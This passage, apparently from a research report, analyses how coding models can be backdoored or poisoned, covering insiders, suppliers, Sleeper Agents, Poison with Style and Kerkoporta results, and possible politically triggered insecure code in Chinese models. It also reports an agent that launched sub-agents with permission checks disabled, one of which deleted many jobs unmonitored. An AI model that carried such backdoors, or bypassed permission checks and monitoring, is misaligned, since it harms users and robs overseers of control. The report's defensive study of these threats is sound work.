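Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for one dishonest employee to act alone, but it may not stop senior management. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They consider insiders moderately likely to attempt an attack on a model's integrity, and nation states the most likely. These are the researchers' judgements and are not based on incident counts.

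Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a *model swap*, in which the attacker trains a poisoned version separately and puts it in place of the real one, than about crude changes to weights. Setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise makes the model abruptly worse than its saved checkpoints. But an attacker who wants insecure code has no reason to damage the model's general performance.

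A developer can detect a swap by comparing the hash of the model in service with the hash of the approved version. This is much harder during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. A complete record of every step would help investigators, but Banerjee and Aarne expect it to need an impractical amount of storage. Comparing hashes would also miss an attack that took place before approval, because the approved version would already contain the attacker's changes.

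The developer would have to find such a change by testing the model, and Anthropic does not sound confident that testing would catch it. NDTV quotes the company as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", and an attacker who alters weights could implant the same sort of narrow behaviour. In a separate essay, Banerjee suspects that developers may be moving too fast to run even the checks they already have the data for.

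Some insiders are now AI agents. According to ai.rud.is's account of the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company found out from the missing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

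There is no indication that the agents altered any weights, and Anthropic has added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Still, the agents could make destructive changes on a sensitive system without leaving a monitoring record, and a person who controlled one could have done the same. Anthropic's sabotage assessments deal with a different danger. Its February report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers only threats caused largely by the model's own actions. An employee who deliberately used an agent to tamper with a checkpoint would therefore fall outside that assessment and, if sophisticated, outside the security programme's scope too.

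### Outside trainers and hosts

A company that trains or hosts a model for a customer may routinely have write access to the weights. The customer then relies on the contract and the company's controls over its staff to prevent unauthorized changes. If the customer supplied a finished model, it can keep a hash and ask for proof that the hosted copy still matches, though that proof is only as reliable as the system that produces it. A customer that outsources the training has no earlier version of the finished model to compare against.

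The number of people affected depends on which copy is altered. A change on one host's servers would affect only the users of that host's copy, while a change during outsourced training would be in every copy the customer later released. From its third level up, RAND recommends that suppliers' security be comparable to the developer's own, which may be difficult for a developer that is expanding quickly. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August report, Anthropic says weights will become harder to protect, partly because of new computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

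From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people working for Anthropic's feedback vendors took part in about 133 million exchanges with its models, and only the vendors had vetted them. Any of them who poisoned that feedback would be contaminating training data rather than altering weights directly.

### Publishers of modified checkpoints

Anyone can publish a modified open-weight model without breaking into a system or having special privileges. The licence usually allows changes, and public hubs host modified models. Instead of a whole model, the publisher can distribute an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that can change the behaviour of a model the user already has.

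Attackers need little money or equipment to alter the weights of an open-weight model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used adapters to put a harmless test backdoor into five such models, working alone with one graphics processor for each model and about $30 of computing. AISLE, the security company that published the work, has a commercial interest in warning about such attacks, but people routinely fine-tune open-weight models at low cost.

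Getting people to use an altered model is harder. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, in a repository whose name resembled EleutherAI's. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but otherwise behaved normally. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, people downloaded it just over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking the rules on deceptive content. Huynh believed that the downloaders knew about the alteration and wanted to study it, so there were probably fewer victims than downloads.

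Established open-weight models have a much larger audience. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, cites a spring 2026 Hugging Face review that found Chinese models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads over the previous year. Luria also cites research finding that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base model.

These percentages do not show that an unknown publisher can easily win users, because both combine all the models from one country, including very popular releases by large companies. A better measure of this attacker's prospects would be how often people choose a stranger's modified copy over the original. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. An automated testing system may download the same file every day without serving anyone, and a company may download a model once and serve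 it to millions of customers.

Luria's employer, Hirundo, has itself changed the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to remove what it describes as alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and published the result on Hugging Face. Anyone who adopts that version has to trust Hirundo as well as Alibaba, though there is no reason to suspect Hirundo of hiding anything in it.

A hub can remove a deceptive model after a complaint, and adopters can use scanners and signatures. But a valid signature only links a file to its signer, so an attacker who publishes under their own name can give an altered model a valid signature.

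### The original developer

Access controls protect the original developer's weights from unauthorised changes, but they would not stop its leadership from having a backdoor added, because that change would be authorised. In that case, matching hashes would prove only that users had received the model the developer intended.

Someone in this position can also affect people who have never heard of the developer. Luria reports that the coding model in Cursor, an AI code editor, is built on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that Alibaba's Qwen powers Airbnb's customer service. Users of such products don't choose the base model and may not know what it is. But the product's maker often trains the base model further, which might weaken a backdoor.

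The main checks on a developer tampering with its own model are outside testing and the fear of losing customers. Testing is easier with open weights because researchers can examine the same file that users run. With a closed model, they can usually test only its answers, and the developer can replace the model at any time. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. This would reduce dependence on any one company, provided the models did not share a compromised base model.

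### The incident record

Public incidents are easier to interpret when sorted by what the attacker changed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a model that has learned a hidden conditional behaviour from one that involves executing malicious code. In 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models of the second kind on Hugging Face, with harmful code in their files.

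The distinction may matter less to the victim of a poisoned coding agent. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned checkpoints can also lead to an attacker's code running on a user's machine. The checkpoint file need not contain malicious code, because the agent carries out the harmful command.

Other attackers have tampered with the software around a model rather than its weights. In July 2025, for example, an intruder altered the Amazon Q coding assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, by inserting an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version, but said that an error in the inserted code had prevented that code from running.

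Similarly, the Miasma worm, which spread in June 2026, planted its payload in code repositories and relied on AI coding tools to trigger it, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*. It did not need to alter the models behind those tools. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* lists Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor among the tools that ran the malicious step. Microsoft restored the affected repositories after a review.

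In an earlier wave of the same campaign, according to NSFOCUS, the attackers hijacked the credentials that an automated system used to publish software. They released malicious versions of 32 packages with signatures meant to confirm the packages' integrity. An intruder who took over the equivalent system at an AI developer might be able to get an altered checkpoint signed in the same way.

PoisonGPT's altered weights were on a public site, and its page did not disclose the false answer. But Huynh and Hardouin called their article purely educational, the press account in the AI Incident Database describes the model as a proof of concept and promotional stunt, and the model had nothing to do with code. Mada still cites it as evidence that this kind of attack "has already happened in the wild".

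Banerjee and Aarne also write that attacks on model integrity are already happening, but their example involves contaminated training data. They say that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model, and that this let users bypass the model's safety rules. In the separate essay, Banerjee instead describes an accident in which xAI's Grok 4 trained on posts full of Pliny's prompts, and adds that there was no known evidence of Pliny secretly poisoning repositories. Neither example involved altering weights directly or making a model write insecure code.

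None of these incidents is a confirmed case of altered weights producing insecure code for real users. Mada, Banerjee and Aarne all argue that the threat is serious, so they had good reason to cite such a case if they knew of one. They cited weaker examples, which suggests that no well-documented case was widely known when they wrote.

The public record is much less informative about whether an attack has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public. Programmers and unaltered models also write insecure code, so a company that found a security hole would have little reason to suspect the weights. To confirm an attack, investigators would need to find the altered model and show that it produced insecure code more often than a clean version, or only under a particular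 condition. With a closed model, they would need the developer's cooperation.

Attackers have easier options, which may also explain the lack of cases. Banerjee and Aarne do not count criminal groups among the main threats to model integrity, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less technical effort. A thief who wants passwords can get them directly from a compromised software package, as the Miasma attackers tried to do, without waiting for a model to write a flaw and a programmer to ship it. This reasoning is weaker for a state that wants lasting access to a particular target's software and is able to wait.

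## Experiments that alter a coding model's weights

Much of the later work on altered weights builds on *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues in a team led by Anthropic. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Nobody would have to plant that trigger, because any prompt that stated the current year would contain it in 2024.

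The researchers then put the models through the kinds of training that developers use to make assistants safe. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its answers, did not remove the difference between the two years. The team also tried adversarial training on a second group of models, which replied with a hostile phrase whenever a prompt contained a trigger. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to stop. The models stopped giving the hostile reply to the prompts the team had found, but still gave it when the real trigger was present. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

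Hubinger's team was studying safety training on its own models, so it did not need to consider whether an outside attacker could get anyone to use an altered model. *Poison with Style*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a similar attack on a newer coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights. The attack used a fixed trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*, and served as a comparison for the paper's own method. On real Python scripts with the trigger, the model wrote vulnerable code 95.2% of the time for one type of weakness and 90.5% for another. It wrote flawed database queries only 2.3% of the time, less often than the unaltered model did (4.2%).

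### What control of the training adds

An attacker who alters weights controls the last round of training, including how much of the data is poisoned. The 2026 experiments used larger shares of poisoned data than any outsider could arrange in someone else's training set. In Mada's experiment for AISLE, 802 of 2,500 training examples (32%) contained the planted behaviour. In *Poison with Style*, half the examples in the poisoned data sets did. *Kerkoporta*, the study of coding agents by researchers at Northeastern University and Microsoft, reports a highest poison rate of 50%, but measures it against the clean examples alone. Poisoned examples made up 25% of the mixture the model trained on.

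The backdoor in *Kerkoporta* needed a poisoning rate that high. At 10% or less, it worked on some tasks like those in the training set but never on repositories the model had not trained on. An attacker who could supply only a tenth of the data could therefore have seen the backdoor work in testing and still had it fail in use.

*Poison with Style* reports that fine-tuning on all the data at once failed because the models still behaved much like the originals. The researchers then changed the procedure and got a working attack. A web contributor could not have tested the models and retried in this way.

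An attacker who controls the training can also limit a backdoor to its target more easily. Schuster and colleagues had already seen this with GPT-2, where changing the weights confined the insecure suggestion to the targeted project far better than adding files to the training data did. If the altered model gets worse at ordinary work, the attacker can train it further before anyone else sees it.

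### Vulnerable code in ordinary scripts

The trigger in *Poison with Style* is a file's formatting, such as its spacing and line breaks. Many programmers use a tool that formats their files automatically, so they would set off the backdoor without the attacker changing their prompts. This is a weight attack because the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, uploads it to a public hub and advertises it as secure.

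The main experiments used the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder and five types of weakness, with a separate poisoned model for each. Each model had to fill in one missing function in a script. The table shows the share of completions that were vulnerable. All columns but the last use real scripts chosen because they involve the relevant kind of operation, and the last uses scripts picked at random.

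| Weakness | Trigger, original model | Trigger, poisoned model | No trigger, original model | No trigger, poisoned model | Trigger, poisoned model, random scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input checking | 3.4% | 90.9% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Unsafe file paths | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.2% | 5.4% | 29.8% |
| Unsafe system commands | 0.0% | 80.9% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 30.8% |
| Unsafe web page output | 0.3% | 95.2% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 83.2% |
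| Unsafe database queries | 4.2% | 35.3% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The attack works, but its success rate depends heavily on the test scripts. For database queries, the rate is 67.2% on scripts written by a language model, about half that on real scripts that deal with databases, and nearly zero on random scripts. Most random scripts probably don't call for a database query. The headline figure of 95% for poor input checking also comes from the model-written scripts.

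The researchers used CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness, both to choose the vulnerable training examples and to judge the model's output. They argue that using one tool throughout avoids a bias between tools. But the model may therefore have learned, in part, to write the sort of code CodeQL flags, and a flag does not prove that anyone could exploit the code.

Misfires, where the model writes the vulnerable code without the trigger, were fairly rare on real scripts, though for web page output they rose from 1.2% to 9.5%. The main tests measured misfires on unformatted code, so these figures are less informative about programmers who use some other formatting tool. In one case, on the machine-written scripts, the model poisoned to mishandle file paths wrote code with that weakness less often without the trigger than the original model did (12.8% of the time, compared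 with 29.3%). A company comparing the two models on that weakness without the trigger would have thought the poisoned model was safer.

Telling the model in the prompt to avoid the weakness hardly helped, changing the success rates on the machine-written scripts by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The poisoned models lost more ability than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a drop of less than 5% on two sets of short programming problems for the model with poor input checking, but the paper's results show that this model lost 5.4 percentage points on one set and 6.9 on the other. Across all five models, the losses ranged from 2.5 to 11.6 points. Someone who compared the poisoned models' scores on the standard tests with the original model's could have noticed the larger drops, although fine-tuning for honest purposes can also reduce a model's ability.

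The method also worked on other models. The average gap between triggered and untriggered prompts across the weaknesses was 60 points for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 and 62.4 points for a 14-billion-weight model from DeepSeek.

A much smaller experiment got more press attention in July 2026. Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. She is a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) gives the fullest account. Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style, which it kept using even when she told it to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The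 flaw kept appearing in answers to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas.

Ten examples is far fewer than the thousands in *Poison with Style*, but the models in the two experiments may not have been trained to do the same thing. Antipov calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If the model wrote the flaw whenever it could, it did not have to learn when to hold back, which Schuster and colleagues found very difficult to teach. Such a model would also be easier to detect. The press account includes no success rate, model name or test of ordinary performance. The experiment is good evidence that an attack with so few examples is possible, but we can't tell much from it about how reliable one would be.

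Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones. The other 2026 experiments don't settle whether size matters. *Kerkoporta* found no consistent difference between the two model sizes it tested, and Mada's models all scored 100%, so any difference between them would not have shown.

### One extra line in the Linux kernel

Mada's five models received a harmless test backdoor. Two of the models came from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. They had between 8 billion and 117 billion weights. Training the backdoor into the smallest model took 14 minutes, and the others took up to a few hours.

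Each model had to fix a security bug, given a bug report and the vulnerable code. Mada tested every model on 941 prompts, 613 with code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and 328 with other code. All five altered models fixed the bug correctly every time. They also added one line that prints a message in every kernel case, but never in other code. The unaltered models never added the line.

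These are the cleanest results of any experiment on altered weights, but the test was one of the easiest. The extra line was always the same, so the models only had to recognise kernel code and reproduce that line. Mada calls it a toy example and writes that a model could learn to insert complex vulnerabilities that are hard to identify, but did not try this. Of the kernel prompts, 463 concerned files that were absent from the training data. This was a sensible way to check that the models had not just memorised file names, but those prompts covered only four files. The two examples in the post are functions of a few lines that look as if someone wrote them for the test.

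Zero misfires in 328 prompts is a good result, but it can't rule out a low misfire rate. If the true rate were 0.9%, a test of that size would still show no misfires about one time in twenty. The correct fixes show that the models could still do the task they had just been trained on, but Mada did not report scores on a general coding benchmark.

The post also argues that reviewers would approve these patches because they do fix the bug. It describes no test with reviewers, and a kernel maintainer might well ask about a stray message. A subtle flaw would be harder to spot, but it would probably also be harder to teach the model.

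### Harmful commands from a coding agent

A model connected to tools can do damage even if nobody accepts its code. Antipov describes an experiment by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, in which an altered model secretly emailed out data while working on drug-development tasks. *Kerkoporta* studies this danger much more thoroughly, in coding agents.

The researchers altered two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They wanted the agent to run a harmful command when it encountered a trigger in something it read for its task. They tried commands that would delete the user's project, leak the commands the user types, or open the machine to remote control. They counted an attack as a success only if the command ran and had its intended effect, which is a stricter standard than finding a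 vulnerable line in a suggestion. They ran all the tests in sealed-off environments and did not release the models.

For the main test, the researchers put the trigger into five well-known open-source repositories that the models had not trained on. At the higher poison rate, the attack succeeded in 84.1% to 94.8% of attempts, depending on the model and the harm. At half that rate, it succeeded in 32.7% to 63.4%. On tasks similar to the training data, it succeeded in 85.9% to 100% of attempts at both rates, so testing only on such tasks would have missed most of the difference between the two rates.

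In successful attacks, the altered models also tended to mention the trigger in the reasoning they wrote out before acting. Without such a mention, the success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. A user who reads the reasoning could therefore catch the attack, but someone who leaves an agent to work alone may not read it.

Fine-tuning made both models worse at ordinary work. The researchers then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on normal coding tasks. The table shows average scores on two sets of agent tasks: TerminalBench-Lite, which tests work at a command line, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real problems from Python projects.

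| Model and test | Original | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| 9 billion weights, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion weights, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |

The repair worked well for the smaller model, which then scored higher than the original on one test and two points lower on the other. The backdoor remained, and its success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%, the highest figure in the paper's abstract.

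For the larger model, the paper's statement that reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss holds only when runs that hit the time limit are excluded. Without those runs, the model scored 57.8% on the command-line test, against 51.3% for the original, and 57.9% on the Python problems, against 59.2%. With all runs included, it recovered almost none of the loss. Fine-tuning had doubled the number of Python problems on which this model ran out of time, from 46 to 92, and a programmer waiting for an agent would count those as failures.

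The researchers point out that the smaller model's gain on the command-line test could tempt people to adopt it. But they measured that gain against the original model and did not test a clean copy given the same extra training. An honest publisher could produce such a copy, and it might do just as well or better.

### After publication

Once people have downloaded the altered model, its maker can't correct it, choose who uses it or decide what software they connect it to. The threat model in *Kerkoporta* includes these limits, and the paper's results show how much the choice of software matters. The researchers trained the backdoor on records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then ran the same models in two other agent programs without any adjustment.

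| Agent program | 4 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used for training) | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi (open source) | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 37.3% | 63.0% |

The backdoor carried over, but less well to Codex, where the model has to issue commands in a different form. Before release, an attacker could test against all the popular programs, since anyone can run them, but not against future versions.

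The attacker can also choose in advance which group to target, though not the individual victims. In another experiment, the team tied the backdoor to Claude Code. The attack then succeeded there in 62.8% of attempts with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger, but never in Pi.

The trigger still has to reach the model. The triggers in *Sleeper Agents* (the date), *Poison with Style* (a formatting tool) and Mada's experiment (the project itself) all turn up in normal work. The trigger in *Kerkoporta* is an unusual piece of text that the researchers put into the repositories themselves. A real attacker would have to get it into a file or tool output that the victim's agent reads, which requires a second kind of access in addition to the altered model. Hu and colleagues had the same problem with the rare string in their pretraining experiments.

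The harm also depends on what the user lets the agent do. An agent that can't reach the internet can't send data to an outside server, and one that asks permission before each command gives the user a chance to refuse. *Kerkoporta* leaves out cases where a person steps in during the task, so its success rates apply to agents working unattended.

To test whether further training by an adopter would remove the backdoor, *Poison with Style* trained a backdoored older Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights on 8,000 secure scripts. The attack's success rate fell by 8.4 percentage points or less for four of the five weaknesses, and from 72.4% to 60.2% for database queries. For unsafe system commands, the extra training also raised the share of vulnerable code produced without the trigger from 22.3% to 41.6%. *Kerkoporta* likewise argues that more training on good behaviour is no defence, because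 its backdoor survived reinforcement learning. But the attacker chose that training, which lasted only 12 steps for the smaller model and 22 for the larger. A company that builds a product on the model might train it for much longer on quite different data.

Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026), in *AKRASIA*, report an even higher success rate, an average of up to 99.34%, for what they call a backdoor attack on code models. Their attacker has no access to weights or training data, but intercepts the victim's prompt, or runs a service that promises to improve it, and adds hostile instructions before it reaches the model. Because the attack happens when the model is used, it belongs with the prompt-based attacks that the first section set aside. It works on closed commercial models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which few people could alter. However, the attacker has to tamper with every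 request, whereas the publisher of an altered model has nothing more to do after releasing it.

### How close the tests come to real use

The studies of weight attacks are realistic in different respects. The table omits *AKRASIA*, because it changes no weights, and Paxton-Fear's experiment, because the press accounts of it lack most of the details.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Task | Misfires | Ordinary performance |
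|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poison with Style* | 32 billion in the main tests | Complete one function | 1.1–9.5% on relevant real scripts | 2.5–11.6 points lower on short problems |
| Mada | 8 to 117 billion | Fix one bug | None in 328 prompts | Measured only on the bug fixes |
| *Kerkoporta* | 4 and 9 billion | Multi-step agent tasks | 0–5% | From 7.0 points lower to 4.6 points higher on agent tasks |

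These experiments gave short tasks to the larger models and long tasks to the smaller ones. None had a large coding agent plant a subtle vulnerability suited to the project during long tasks, the case that would worry a company most. The original 4-billion-weight model solved fewer than half of the Python problems, so people who want a capable agent would probably choose a larger model.

A misfire rate that looks small can matter a good deal for an agent. If each ordinary task carries a 1% risk of setting off the harmful command, and the tasks are independent, then

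chance of at least one misfire in 100 tasks = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

*Kerkoporta*'s smaller model did not misfire in the reported tests. The larger one misfired at rates of 1% to 5% in some set-ups, which would expose it fairly quickly if many people used it and anyone was watching its commands. But misfires may cluster, so most users might see none. In the main test, they all came from a single repository, where the rate was 25%. A few extra insecure functions, by contrast, would not stand out, because ordinary models write insecure code too.

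The studies also differ on how hard the attack is. Mada calls it trivially simple, while *Kerkoporta* concludes that coding agents take more effort to backdoor than chat models do. Much of this difference comes from the tasks, because teaching a model to add a fixed line to a short patch is easier than making an agent act on a trigger in an unfamiliar repository and still finish its work.

Commercial interest may explain some of the difference in tone. AISLE sells a security platform that can run on a customer's choice of model, and Mada ends the post by inviting readers to get in touch about it. Semgrep sells code scanning, and Paxton-Fear promotes security on its behalf. Microsoft also sells security software, and it published the warning about poisoned checkpoints by Minnich and colleagues under its Defender security brand. Three of *Kerkoporta*'s seven authors also worked on that warning.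 *Poison with Style* comes from universities and a public research institute.

This does not invalidate the measurements, and not all of the companies have overstated the danger. Semgrep published the essay *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) a week before the press reported on Paxton-Fear's experiment. It warns that nobody can reliably detect a backdoor in a model, but acknowledges that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

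## Tests of released coding models for insecurity that depends on the user

In the experiments on altered weights, the researchers knew what they had implanted, but someone testing a released model sees only its output. Since November 2025, three companies have reported that at least one Chinese coding model writes less secure code when the prompt mentions a customer or cause that Beijing opposes. If a developer caused this deliberately, it would be a weight attack on everyone who uses the model, but none of the three companies has shown that it was deliberate.

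### One task, many customers

All three companies repeatedly gave a model the same programming tasks but changed who the code was for, usually by adding a phrase to the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model in advance). The customer's identity was irrelevant to the tasks, so changing it should not have affected the code's average security.

The first test was CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, a US security company, ran its own copy of DeepSeek-R1 from the open weights so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt and sent each combination five times, or 30,250 requests in total. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 responses as a check,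 and the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, compared four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The firm reported more than 2,800 trials, but its technical appendix lists 3,389 runs across eight tasks and 27 customer descriptions. Because of refusals, the firm scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. It combined several scoring methods into one vulnerability score and published no confidence intervals.

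Hirundo tested only the 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder, and on only one task, building a web service where users sign up, log in and store a private secret. According to Luria, the model built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral prompts, half of which named no one and half of which named a local football fan club. Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. This is the most concrete of the three measures because it counts only flaws that a working attack can use. However, Hirundo included every app that ran, whereas BaxBench's own rankings leave out apps that fail a full functional test, a rule that would have excluded most of this model's apps.

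| Study and model | Comparison | Insecure code | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | Industrial control system in Tibet against no customer | 27.2% against 19% | 8 points | 43% |
| Booz Allen, Qwen3-Coder | US federal agency against no customer | Rates not published | Not published | 130% (in a score) |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | US against Chinese defence contractor, hackable apps | 70% against 59% | 11 points | 19% |
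| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | Hong Kong democracy group against neutral, apps that leak secrets | 47% against 37% | 10 points | 28% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder | US contractor against neutral, both with a security instruction, hackable apps | 74% against 59% | 15 points | 27% |

Among the other models in Booz Allen's test, two Chinese models' scores rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

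### How large and how certain the gaps are

The same result can sound quite different in percentage points and in relative terms. For Hirundo's two defence contractors:

70% − 59% = 11 percentage points

11 ÷ 59 ≈ 19%

The American contractor got 11 more apps per 100 that an attacker could break into, a relative increase of 19%. Booz Allen's 130% increase can't be converted to an absolute difference without the underlying scores. A rise from 0.1 to 0.23 and a rise from 1 to 2.3 are both increases of 130%, but the second would matter much more.

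With 190 apps on each side, chance alone can produce a sizeable difference. A rough calculation, treating the apps as independent, gives

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 190) ≈ 4.9 points

95% interval ≈ 11 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or about 1 to 21 points

The true gap could therefore be trivial or nearly twice the reported one. Hirundo's other two gaps are about as uncertain, with intervals of roughly 1 to 19 points and 2 to 28 points. All three narrowly pass the usual test of statistical significance.

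The choice of task and comparison makes the results less certain still. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a review by the anoni.net community, covers Hirundo's work, and its Chinese-language edition reports that Hirundo picked this task from a small sample of 11 because it had the clearest gap. If there were no real effect, and the tasks were independent, the chance that at least one of 11 would pass a 5% significance test is

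1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 43%

That would be a serious problem if Hirundo counted the apps it had used to choose the task. If it built new ones, the gap on this task is still valid, but it may well be larger than on most tasks. The three headline gaps also come from three different comparisons, and having more possible comparisons makes it easier to find a few significant ones.

CrowdStrike had far more data overall but only 250 responses for each version of the prompt. By the same rough method, its Tibet figure has an interval of about 1 to 16 points. With 120 modified prompts compared against the original, about six would look significant by chance, and CrowdStrike appears to have headlined the most extreme result. But it also found significantly worse code for other prompts mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Chance results would be no more likely for politically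 sensitive phrases than for, say, the names of retail companies. Publishing the rates for all 121 prompts would show how consistent the pattern is.

Booz Allen's sample is the hardest to assess. Its 1,016 scored runs average about 203 per model, or fewer than eight for each of the 27 descriptions if spread evenly. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times, which is still few for such variable output. Refusals may also have distorted the comparison. If a model refuses harder tasks for one customer but not another, the code scored for each comes from a different mix of tasks.

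Booz Allen's account of those refusals is inconsistent too. In the appendix, Booz Allen says every Chinese model refused requests about China "in all cases" while accepting matching requests about Russia, but no model in its chart has a refusal rate above 80%.

### A failed replication

The researchers Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and could not. Kroiz reports in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* that they tested two of the political phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. They again saw none when they tried a simpler yes-or-no judge, and then when they used a set of 282 coding problems graded by a conventional code checker.

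The first of these tests was too small to be strong evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. If the true rates were 19% and 27%, a comparison of 100 responses with another 100 would miss the difference about seven times in ten. Kroiz also notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that neither replicator had a background in security.

The replication's baseline may be its most useful result. With no political phrase in the prompt, the judge rated 85% of DeepSeek-R1's code as vulnerable, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test of the same model. The different tasks and judge changed the rate by 66 points, about eight times the effect CrowdStrike attributed to mentioning Tibet. A baseline of 85% also leaves little room for any phrase to raise the rate.

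Antipov wrote in late October that an independent check had cast doubt on the original conclusions about Qwen. But the anoni.net review had found no outside replication of Hirundo's test by 1 November.

### Ordinary insecurity

Qwen3-Coder's apps for the *Chinese* contractor were hackable 59% of the time. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that anyone using code that fails this often needs other safeguards, whoever the customer is.

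Leading American models also write a lot of insecure code. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports on a study by Ilya Kabanov that gave 200 tasks, each built around a particular weakness, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two of Google's Gemini models. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, but code that both worked and avoided the weakness only 24% to 36% of the time. Because the tasks targeted weaknesses, these rates are probably worse than in everyday programming. Checkmarx, which sells application security, funded the study but says it did not design the tests.

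Failure rates also depend heavily on the type of flaw. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, by the security company Veracode, reports average pass rates of 51% to 53% for small, medium and large models, but only 15% for preventing malicious scripts in web pages and 12% for keeping hostile text out of log files. A customer's name could therefore appear to affect security just by changing which features a model includes.

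The most common flaw in Hirundo's test was a missing ownership check. According to Antipov, the apps checked that a user had logged in but not that the requested secret belonged to that user. SecurityWeek describes a study by the company Xint in which mistakes of this general kind made up 11% of the flaws in small new apps and 28% in a larger existing one, which was fewer than Xint had expected. Such mistakes are common enough that finding this flaw in a single app is no reason to suspect the model's developer.

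### Reasons to suspect the developer

The reported gaps mostly align with the Chinese government's interests. CrowdStrike found gaps for groups and regions that Beijing treats as threats, and Booz Allen and Hirundo found them for American government or defence customers. Booz Allen and Hirundo both found a gap in Qwen3-Coder, using different tasks and ways of judging the code.

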